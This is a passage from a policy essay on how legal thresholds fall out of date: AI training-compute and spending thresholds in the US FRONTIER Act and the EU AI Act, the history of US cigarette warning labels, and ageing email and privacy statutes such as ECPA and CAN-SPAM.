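| 3-fold | Worked example | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ |
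| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 4.0 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²⁰ |

The evidence behind these rates is poor. Few companies publish their training compute, and some of the fitted lines are based on only a handful of models. Ho mentions one line that implied a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Developers can also tune models to do well on the tests that researchers use, which makes progress look faster than it is.

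The lower rows of the table are probably the least reliable, because some improvements matter much more in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If later improvements also help less in smaller runs, the same yearly factor might not hold for three years, because the training run needed for a fixed ability gets smaller each year. But these experiments were tiny compared with a frontier training run, and they did not test improvements in data.

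All the estimates in the table show a decline, though at different rates. Even at the slowest rate, a fixed threshold is eight times too high after three years.

### Small models and long answers

A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Ho recounts that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. The U.S. House bill counts compute from the original training run and from later changes such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definition doesn't mention the compute that went into a separate teacher model. A large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, so a distilled model with nearly the same abilities as its teacher could fall outside it.

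Distillation mostly helps developers catch up with the leading models, so a dangerous ability could still appear first in a very large model that the threshold covers. That would give the government some warning, but perhaps not much. In October, the best model that anyone could download was only six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

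Another way around the threshold is to spend more computation when the model is used, for example by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times the usual computation per answer. This is expensive for a product with millions of users, but someone planning an attack may need only a few good answers.

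None of the training-compute rules that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed imposed duties based on the computation used to run a model. Ord suggested adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considered counting all computation and having cloud companies track it, but warned that this would be more intrusive because someone would have to learn what customers were using it for.

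### Why raising the number makes the second error worse

Suppose the Under Secretary, who could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, quadruples it every year to keep pace with the largest training runs. After three years, it would be 6.4 × 10²⁷ operations. By then, the dangerous ability in the worked example would need only 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold would be about 1,700 times too high. If the Under Secretary had left it at 10²⁶, it would be 27 times too high.

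A power to lower the threshold would help, but a threshold of 3.7 × 10²⁴ would cover even more models than the 165 forecast to be above 10²⁵ at the end of 2028, and most of them would probably be harmless. The largest training runs are growing while the compute needed to train a dangerous model is falling, so any single threshold will before long either miss many dangerous models or cover many harmless ones.

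### Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold applies to any model that reaches a certain level in tests, however its developer trained it. It therefore covers models that reach that level through more efficient training or distillation. It also covers models that reach it through long reasoning, provided the testers allow as much computation as a determined user would.

A capability threshold is much harder to administer, though. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what it must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can check it. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, but a capability threshold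 does badly on all three because nobody can test a model before it exists, and testing requires experts with access to the model.

Capability thresholds are also hard to word precisely. One of Anthropic's is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 25% for how well it defined its thresholds in numbers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes setting numerical thresholds by estimating the harm from a set of scenarios with and without AI, then working out how that harm changes with a model's test scores. Analysts could revise the estimates as tests improve. But a regulator would have to defend every assumption between a test score and an expected number of deaths, and a developer with good lawyers could challenge any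 of them.

Someone also has to decide which models qualify. The FRONTIER Act has large developers identify their own risk thresholds, subject to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, but only after the compute threshold has brought them under the law. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which set up a voluntary program for testing models before release, instead has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have enough cyber ability to count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests. The agency can change the tests as models improve, without waiting for Congress. But because the tests are classified, outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The White House finished the program's framework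 in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the program covers among the unknowns.

Tests go out of date as well. Ho notes that AI benchmarks saturate quickly, which means new models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer be used to tell them apart. A law with a fixed passing score on such a test would eventually cover almost every new model, though this is a safer mistake than missing the dangerous ones. Congress could instead name the dangerous ability in the statute and let an agency replace the tests, but the agency would have to keep replacing them.

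*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a definition that needs no updating, which covers models no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. But it would drop a model that fell more than a year behind, even if that model could still help with a biological weapon.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes how researchers disagree about whether to use compute at all. Some favor combining it with other measures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using it as a first filter to find models that need closer testing. This seems the most workable approach, because a harmless model caught by the filter would need a test rather than the full set of duties. The threshold could therefore be much lower than 10²⁶, though an official would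 still need the power to lower it further.

### Thresholds based on money

A spending threshold applies to a developer rather than a model, so a company can't avoid it by splitting the work among several small models. The company knows its budget before it starts training, and auditors can check its accounts. Dean Ball, a policy writer, drafted a statute that defines AI research and development spending using standard accounting rules, which auditors already know.

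Dollar thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some of that money went to running models for customers, which the FRONTIER Act would not count as development spending. Still, by 2030 many more companies may reach the $10 billion needed for the bill's top tier. Raising the thresholds would be a reasonable response.

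Cheaper training causes the opposite error, in which a spending threshold misses a capable model. A small company that reproduces last year's best model for a few million dollars would not reach any of the bill's spending tiers. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that another House bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train. As chips get cheaper, $100 million buys more computation, so the amount of compute needed to reach that threshold would rise every year without anyone deciding to raise it.

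The FRONTIER Act's tiers also have a gap at the top, because they require revenue as well as spending. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could spend $5 billion on training and never have to publish a safety framework.

The bill requires a frontier developer to meet all of its criteria, so a company that spends $20 billion on AI but trains every model with less than 10²⁶ operations is not covered. If Congress let high spending or a dangerous test result alone bring a developer under the law, a compute threshold that was too high would matter much less. The Under Secretary could then raise the threshold to exempt ordinary models without also exempting the dangerous ones covered by the other criteria.

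## The EU AI Act: a threshold the regulator can move

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also uses a compute threshold to pick out the most capable models. The regulator can raise or lower it without a new law, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases.

The comparison is fair because the AI Act limits what the EU's 27 member states may add. It is a regulation, adopted under the treaty article on the single market, so it applies directly in every member state. According to its opening recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If those rules go out of date, France has about as little room to fix them alone as California would under the FRONTIER Act.

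### How the Commission can change the number

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Erben, Negele and colleagues explain these duties in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

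*Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the Commission could also add other thresholds. That might allow a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, which Toby Ord has suggested.

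The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, a measure it writes itself. Its power to do so comes from an earlier law passed by the EU's two lawmaking bodies, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. A delegated act may add to or amend only the "non-essential" parts of a law.

According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults experts from each member state before adopting the act. It then notifies Parliament and the Council. Either can stop the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. An objection takes a majority of all members of Parliament, including those who don't vote, or a qualified majority of governments in the Council.

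Blocking an update is in one way easier than under the Congressional Review Act, because either the European Parliament or the Council can do it alone. But the consequences are milder, because the Commission can try again with a similar act.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power. Otherwise it lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the extension. So if nobody acts, the Commission keeps the power but the threshold stays the same.

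Article 97 lists every provision that the Commission can change or supplement this way. The list includes the threshold and the criteria for designating individual models, but not Article 55, which contains the main duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can therefore change which models the duties cover but not the duties themselves. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary nearly the opposite powers, to make the framework requirements stricter but not to extend them to smaller models.

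### Exceptions for individual models

A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If the Commission agrees, the model is exempt from the extra duties without any change to the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Officials are still working out how to apply some of them. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure how widely a model is used, because some harms, such as those from bias, grow with the number of users.

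These exceptions make an outdated number less harmful than it would be under a strict cutoff like the FRONTIER Act's. But a model can be designated only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and those models keep improving.

In the earlier example, a model that can help with a biological weapon needs only 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations by 2029, which is below the EU threshold too. It would probably be far less capable than the best models of 2029, so the Commission would have to argue that its *impact* was equivalent to theirs. That might be hard before anyone had used the model to cause harm. The Act is better suited to tracking the frontier than to tracking a dangerous ability once it requires little compute.

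### A yearly review that leaves out the threshold

The European Commission's *Article 112* page gives a long schedule of reviews. None of them is specifically about the compute threshold.

| When | What the Commission must review |
|---|---|
| Every year | The list of banned AI practices and the list of high-risk uses |
| By August 2028 | The broader areas on the high-risk list, the transparency rules, supervision, and the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models |
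| By August 2029 | The Act as a whole |
| By August 2031 | Enforcement |

The 2028 and 2029 reviews recur every four years, except for the review of the AI Office. The Commission could examine the compute threshold at any time, but the first scheduled review broad enough to include it is in 2029.

The yearly review started slowly. The Act took effect in August 2024 and requires an assessment "once a year", which suggests a first one by August 2025. The European Commission consulted governments and the public that spring and summer, but did not issue its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) until May 20, 2026. By then its evidence was a year old. Officials had sorted through 3,791 reported AI incidents, the last from May 2025.

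The review identified one clear gap in the bans, which did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission decided to wait on almost everything else. Most member states that took part saw no need for changes, largely because the bans had applied only since February 2025 and the high-risk rules did not apply yet. One government suggested banning AI systems designed to create or spread malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the risk well enough and marked it for further monitoring.

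Waiting was reasonable, since officials had little experience to learn from. But the wait shows that a yearly review can produce very little in a law's first years, when AI may change most. The Commission wrote that its next assessment was due in 2026.

### Codes, guidelines and standards

Much of the detail for general-purpose models is in documents that the Commission can change without a delegated act.

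The most important is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission also uses it to judge the approaches of companies that haven't signed. A new edition could therefore raise expectations across the industry, including for tests of biological risk. GovAI finds that developers currently have considerable discretion in evaluating and reporting that risk, which makes their results hard to compare.

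The Commission can also interpret the code without rewriting it. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which gives a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility for risk within a company. The Commission can issue such guidance quickly, but cannot use it to add a legal duty that the Act lacks.

According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a smaller or more efficient version of a large model as a general-purpose model if the large one was. That interpretation deals with part of the distillation problem, but it doesn't settle whether the small model also has systemic risk.

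Technical standards have been much slower. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in 2023 for standards on high-risk AI. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first harmonized standard only in October 2026. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. Without a harmonized standard to follow, developers miss out on the legal presumption of compliance with the Act that following one creates. Following the code does not create that presumption.

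### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU's main update so far came through ordinary legislation. The Commission proposed *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. Parliament and the Council signed it less than eight months later, on July 8, 2026. Its stated purpose was simplification, and it made some duties stricter while delaying or weakening others.

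| Amendment | Direction |
|---|---|
| Bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without consent, from December 2026 | Stricter |
| Gives the AI Office sole supervision of more AI systems, with powers to inspect and fine | Stricter |
| Moves the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and border control, from August 2026 to December 2027 | Delayed |
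| Moves the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 | Delayed |
| Gives generative AI systems already on the market four more months to mark their output as artificial | Delayed |
| Requires companies to support their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it | Looser |
| Extends simplified paperwork to more small and medium-sized companies | Looser |

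The new bans close the gap that the yearly review found, but the review probably did little to bring them about. Only legislation can change the list of banned practices, and a suitable bill happened to be available. The Omnibus had already been under negotiation for six months when the review came out.

The delays will also make later reviews less useful. The Commission said it needed practical experience before it could judge the high-risk list, and it will now get that experience at least sixteen months later. The delay happened mainly because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. A law with several ways to update its rules can still fall behind if the institutions needed to apply them don't exist yet.

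The Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models mostly unchanged. It did not amend Articles 51, 52 and 112 or Annex XIII, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, as planned. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

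An amendment in the Omnibus weakened one tool for updating these rules. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. The Omnibus did so on the ground that codes have limited legal effect and formal approval was not strictly necessary. The Commission must still assess whether the code is adequate and publish the result.

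### Whether the Commission will use its power

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have adopted or proposed any delegated act on the compute threshold, which is still 10²⁵.

Erben and colleagues, experts whom the Joint Research Centre consulted, recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ because the lower number would capture older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They thought a compute threshold works best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and suggested reviewing it twice a year. The Joint Research Centre published this as the experts' opinion, not the Commission's.

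They also described an automatic method that would keep the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, so the Commission would not have to decide each time. If David Sacks is right that the leading models used roughly 10²⁷ operations, this would also give 10²⁶ today. Erben and colleagues acknowledged that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold instead, but they relied on designation to catch the models it missed, which works only if officials find out about those models.

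Keeping the lower threshold provides some margin of safety. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ will cover models with that ability for about two years longer than 10²⁶ would. If it falls tenfold a year, the advantage is only one year. But the lower threshold also requires more companies to carry out the full set of systemic-risk duties, since the Act has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's lighter tier for small developers.

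The power to raise or lower the threshold is clearly better than the power only to raise it. But the Commission may face pressure only to raise it. Developers just above the threshold have a direct interest in raising it, while the general public, who would benefit from a lower one, mostly don't know it exists. Member states cannot create pressure by passing their own frontier AI laws, as American states have done.

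The courts offer a partial remedy. In 2013 the Commission missed a legal deadline for a delegated act defining hormone-disrupting chemicals. Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to act. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017, almost four years late. A similar case about the compute threshold would be harder to win, because Article 51 sets no date and a court would first have to decide that a change had become "necessary". The FRONTIER Act's requirement to publish a decision on the thresholds at least every two years would be much simpler for a court to apply.

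## Cigarette warnings: fixed by Congress from 1984

Cigarette packs sold in the United States in late 2026 carry four warnings that Congress wrote in 1984. Congress put the exact words in a statute, barred anyone else from requiring additional warnings on the pack, and for 25 years gave no agency the power to revise them. Few federal ceilings are this old, so the warnings are a test of Buzbee's argument that a ceiling set too low stays too low.

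| Law | Warning on packs | Who could revise the wording | When packs carried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 act | Smoking "may be hazardous" | Congress | 1966 to 1970 |
| 1969 act | Smoking "is dangerous" | Congress | 1970 to 1985 |
| 1984 act | Four rotating warnings | Congress | Since October 1985 |
| 2009 act | Nine warnings with color pictures | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), within limits | Never |

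### The advertising bar that expired

In 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, published a report linking smoking to disease. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, then prepared rules that would have required warnings on packs and in advertisements. According to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, this apparently convinced the tobacco companies that some action by Congress was inevitable. EBSCO's *Federal Law Requires Cigarette Warning Labels* says that Earle Clements, a former senator who lobbied for the industry, urged the companies to seek a labeling law from Congress rather than leave the matter to the FTC. The companies were therefore trying to avoid regulation by a federal agency, rather than by the states as in Hills's account.

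Congress responded with the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965), which required every pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The act barred anyone, including the states and the FTC, from requiring any other statement about smoking and health on a pack. A second clause barred compulsory warnings in advertisements, but it lapsed on July 1, 1969. A New York Times editorial, quoted by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, called the act "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation".

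The expiry date gave federal agencies a chance to act. In February 1969 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, unexpectedly announced that it would propose a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising if Congress let the 1965 provisions expire, according to EBSCO. The FTC also had an advertising rule pending. The industry soon said it was willing to end radio and television advertising by September 1970, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*.

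Congress then passed the *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* (1970), which President Nixon signed nine months after the old bar lapsed. It banned broadcast advertising from January 1971 and changed "may be hazardous" on the pack to "is dangerous". But it replaced the temporary bar with a wider one that had no end date. States could no longer impose on cigarette advertising any "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health. Congress backdated this clause to July 1, 1969, so that states could not take advantage of the gap. It also barred the FTC from acting on its advertising rule until July 1971, and required the agency after that to give Congress six months' notice before any such rule took effect.

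So the expiry did bring Congress back, and the public got a broadcast ban and a somewhat stronger label. In exchange, the states permanently lost power. The same could happen under a law like the June 2026 AI draft, with its three-year limit. In 1969 Congress was responding to a federal agency that had a tougher rule ready. Under the draft, Commerce's rulemaking power would have lapsed along with the bar on state laws, so only the states could have threatened tougher rules.

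### Four warnings and nobody to revise them

The early laws also required the FTC to report to Congress every year on "the effectiveness of cigarette labeling" and recommend legislation if it saw fit. Congress could ignore the advice. In the late 1960s the FTC recommended a label warning that smoking may cause death from cancer and other diseases, but the 1969 label mentioned neither death nor cancer. In 1981 the FTC reported that the warnings had little effect on what the public knew or thought about smoking, and that report led to a new law.

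The *Comprehensive Smoking Education Act* (1984) replaced the single label with four, which manufacturers had to rotate every three months. One lists lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema, and adds that smoking may complicate pregnancy. Another warns pregnant women of fetal injury, premature birth and low birth weight. The third says that quitting greatly reduces serious risks. The last says that cigarette smoke contains carbon monoxide, but doesn't mention the health effects.

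Congress fixed the labels' design as well as their wording. The labels had to go wherever the old label was on the day of enactment, and the letters, apart from the heading, had to stay the same size. No official could change any of this, and the 1969 bar on state requirements remained in place.

The act also deleted the FTC's duty to report on whether the labels worked. The FTC had produced the 1981 report under that duty. The health secretary still had to report every two years on public knowledge of smoking's effects, but nobody had to assess the labels. Congress later ended the FTC's remaining yearly reports on cigarettes, according to a note in the current text of the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act*.

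The Surgeon General concluded in 1986 that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in nonsmokers, and in 1988 that cigarettes are addictive. Neither finding has ever appeared in a required warning on American cigarette packs.

### Whether smokers still notice them

The FDA, which took over cigarette warnings in 2009, concluded in its *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2020) that the 1984 warnings "go unnoticed" and are effectively "invisible". It tested possible replacements in three qualitative and two quantitative studies.

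Cigarette makers dispute those studies' findings. They obtained the raw data in a Georgia lawsuit, and their analysis found no statistically significant difference between the FDA's final warnings and the old carbon monoxide label. The judge thought this contradicted one of the main grounds for the new rule, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA Takes Cigarette Graphic Health Warnings Fight to Eleventh Circuit*. The makers had an obvious interest in that result, and the same judge found the FDA's methodology reasonable. Comparing how well people understand two warnings also does little to show whether smokers still notice a small label that has looked the same since 1985.

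Still, the dispute shows that an agency trying to keep a rule current may have to prove that the new version works better than the old one, and the companies may have better statisticians. The case against the 1984 labels is much stronger on content, because they omit the fact that cigarettes are addictive.

### New warnings that had to wait for pictures

Congress tried to fix most of this in the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009). It wrote nine new warnings, including one on addiction and one on lung disease in nonsmokers, and required them to fill the top half of the front and back of the pack. It gave the FDA 24 months to issue a rule adding color pictures, and let the agency "adjust" the warnings' text if it found that a change would promote greater public understanding of the risks.

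The act loosened preemption in two ways. The bar on additional statements no longer applied to those that the FDA validly required. States could also restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content, so they still couldn't require their own warnings.

The weak point was the start date. The nine warnings would take effect 15 months after the FDA issued its rule on pictures, so without a valid rule, the 1984 warnings would stay.

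For smokeless tobacco, the same act wrote four new text warnings that took effect 12 months after enactment, in June 2010, whether or not the FDA had acted. Congress could have done the same for the text of the nine cigarette warnings and let the pictures follow. Tobacco companies challenged the 2009 act, but the Sixth Circuit upheld the warning requirements in 2012, so the new text would probably have been on packs for well over a decade by now.

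The FRONTIER Act would repeat this mistake for the largest developers it covers. Their duty to hire an outside assessor also would not begin until an official acts. It would be safer for the duty to begin on a fixed date.

### Fifteen years in court

The FDA issued its first picture rule on June 22, 2011, the last day allowed. It paired each of the nine warnings with an image and added a phone number for help with quitting. In 2012 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down under the First Amendment, because the FDA had not shown that the pictures would directly advance its aim of reducing smoking.

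The FDA did not propose another rule until August 2019. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had sued the agency along with other health groups and several pediatricians. It reports that a federal court in Boston found the rule "unlawfully withheld and unreasonably delayed" and ordered the FDA to issue it. The 24-month deadline was something outsiders could enforce in court, but they still waited years for a result.

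The FDA wrote that the new rule, issued in March 2020, aimed to improve public understanding, not to get people to quit. This more modest purpose made the rule easier to defend under the First Amendment. The agency kept only two of Congress's nine warnings and wrote nine of its own, for a total of eleven.

A Texas judge blocked the rule on First Amendment grounds in December 2022. The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in March 2024, finding the warnings "factual and uncontroversial", according to a joint statement from the American Lung Association (2024) and other health groups. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The companies then argued that the FDA had exceeded its powers under the 2009 act, and in January 2025 the Texas judge postponed the rule again.

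The Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement on August 18, 2026. In *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, Judge Don Willett (2026) reasoned for the court that the statute requires each pack to carry "one of the following labels" and then lists nine, so the list is closed. The FDA's power to adjust the text did not let it add warnings, he wrote, because "adjust" was "too modest a verb". The new exception in the preemption clause did not give the FDA that power either, because it only protects requirements that the agency has authority to impose under another provision.

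At the hearing in February, Judge Leslie Southwick asked whether there was a middle ground between the FDA's extensive changes and the companies' wish for "basically chiseling in stone" the text Congress passed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Mulls FDA's Power in Cigarette Health Warning Rule* (2026). The court later ruled only that the companies were likely to win on the number of warnings. It did not decide how far the FDA may rewrite the nine warnings.

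Willett also saw little harm in waiting longer, because the FDA's rule aimed at understanding "in the abstract" and not at lower smoking rates. He noted that the old warnings remained in force. An outdated rule can thus help justify a delay in replacing it, because a court can conclude that the public still has some protection.

The Georgia judge disagreed with the Texas court about the FDA's powers but still vacated the whole rule in 2025, because the agency had not released its raw study data for public comment. The FDA appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where Philip Morris filed its brief in April, according to *Philip Morris Urges 11th Circ. To Affirm FDA Rule Toss* (Caulder, 2026). The FDA would have to win in both circuits, which Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) called increasingly unlikely. It predicted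 that packs would stay free of graphic warnings for the foreseeable future.

Similar wording may matter a lot in the AI bills. The FRONTIER Act's power to update the framework requirements is much broader than a power to "adjust" them, because the bill doesn't fix the number of items. But a court that reads statutes as the Fifth Circuit did would hold officials strictly to the bill's list of catastrophic risks.

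### Why the warnings stayed the same

From 1984 to 2009, the statute set the exact wording of the warnings, so only Congress could change it. After 2009 the FDA had some power to revise the warnings, but the new ones depended on a regulation that the companies could challenge on one legal ground after another.

Preemption only partly explains why cigarette warnings went so long without an update. It stopped states from trying better text warnings for decades, although nobody can know whether any state would have done so. It probably mattered less for picture warnings, because the First Amendment also binds states and a state's picture rule would have faced much the same lawsuit. Smokeless tobacco had a similar bar on additional warnings, but its labels changed in 2010 because Congress set a date, which shows that a legislature can keep a preemptive standard up to date by making the changes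 itself.

The companies clearly wanted the 1965 law, and they fought both picture rules in court. It is less clear how much they did to stop Congress from revising the labels between 1984 and 2009. They may not have needed to do much, because Congress seldom returns to a subject without outside pressure.

### What states and courts could still change

The federal bar covered warnings and advertising, so states raised cigarette taxes and restricted where people could smoke instead. New York's tax has reached $5.35 a pack, and California banned smoking in most indoor workplaces starting in 1995.

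Lawsuits also continued, though the 1969 change of wording limited them. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the family of a smoker who had died of lung cancer sought damages from cigarette makers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the 1965 bar on a required "statement" did not block such suits. The 1969 bar on any "requirement or prohibition" did block claims that later advertising should have carried stronger warnings, but not claims of deliberate fraud. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), the Court ruled 5–4 that smokers could sue over the marketing of "light" cigarettes under a state law against deceptive practices.

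States even won limits on advertising through lawsuits. In 1998 the largest cigarette companies settled with 46 states and agreed to stop advertising on most billboards and using cartoon characters. Three years later the Supreme Court held that the 1969 clause prevented Massachusetts from restricting outdoor cigarette advertising near schools by regulation. The settlement therefore gave states roughly the limits they could not impose by law, but only after years of litigation and evidence of harm on an enormous scale.

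## Email, spam and children's privacy: three ageing technology statutes

Federal laws on email and the web are a closer match for AI than cigarette warnings are, because email and the web changed much faster than cigarettes. Cigarettes changed little between 1984 and 2009, and their warnings went out of date mainly because scientists learned more about smoking. Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) in 1986, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998 and the CAN-SPAM Act, on commercial email, in 2003. ECPA lets states set stronger protections, while CAN-SPAM bars most stricter state laws. COPPA bars only "inconsistent" state laws, and the FTC can revise the rule that implements it.

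### Why old email got less protection

ECPA governs when investigators can make an email provider hand over a customer's messages. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, they need a warrant for a message stored for 180 days or less. To get one, they must show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For an older message, the act also lets them use a subpoena, which often doesn't need a judge's approval, or a court order with a lower standard of proof.

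The rule made some sense in 1986. Storage was expensive and people usually downloaded messages to their own computers, so Congress treated a message left on a provider's server for six months as abandoned. In the 2000s, free webmail led people to keep years of correspondence online, and the rule then gave the weakest protection to most of their mail. No agency had the power to change the six-month threshold.

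A court updated the law instead. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a herbal supplement seller's emails without a warrant. The federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee held that people reasonably expect their stored email to stay private, so the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant however old the message is. But it let prosecutors keep the emails as evidence against Warshak, because the agents had relied in good faith on ECPA, the outdated statute.

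The ruling was binding in only four states, but large email providers began demanding warrants across the country, and the Justice Department adopted the practice of obtaining them in criminal cases.

California then wrote the warrant requirement into its own law in 2015 and extended it to location data and searches of phones. ECPA did not prevent this, but the California law binds only state and local officials, so FBI agents in California still follow the federal rules. A state AI law can have a wider effect because it binds the developer.

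### A unanimous vote that changed nothing

In April 2016 the U.S. House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to end the 180-day rule. The bill, the Email Privacy Act (*H.R. 699*), required a warrant for the contents of any message that a provider "stored, held, or maintained", whatever its age.

The bill stalled in the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Securities and Exchange Commission and other civil agencies, which can issue subpoenas but can't get warrants, wanted to keep a way to get email from providers. Senator John Cornyn proposed an amendment that would have let the FBI collect certain records of people's online activity without a judge's approval. The sponsors, Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy, took the bill off the committee's agenda rather than let it pass with additions they opposed.

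The 180-day rule therefore survived without anyone having to defend it. A bill that looks likely to pass attracts amendments that could not pass alone, and one of those amendments can stop the bill. *Warshak* had probably also made repeal less urgent, since most investigators were already getting warrants.

The House passed the bill again in 2017. The following year the House Rules Committee (2018) received the same warrant language as a proposed amendment to a defense bill. The 180-day rule is still in the U.S. Code, forty years after Congress wrote it.

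Congress can amend ECPA quickly, as it did in 2018 when the Justice Department and the largest technology companies both wanted a change. The CLOUD Act made clear that American providers must hand over data they store abroad if investigators have a warrant. It became law as part of a spending bill, less than two months after its introduction. This fits Hills's view that businesses are good at getting Congress to act, although here they also had the government's support.

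### A spam law that arrived just in time

In September 2003, California passed a strict opt-in spam law, which banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had consented in advance. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. Congress passed CAN-SPAM in December, and most of the federal act also took effect on January 1 (U.S. Code, *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003*, 2003), so California's consent rule never took effect. Several other states lost rules that were already in force.

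CAN-SPAM is an opt-out law. A company may email anyone until that person asks it to stop, and then has ten business days to comply. It must also give a postal address and avoid deceptive subject lines.

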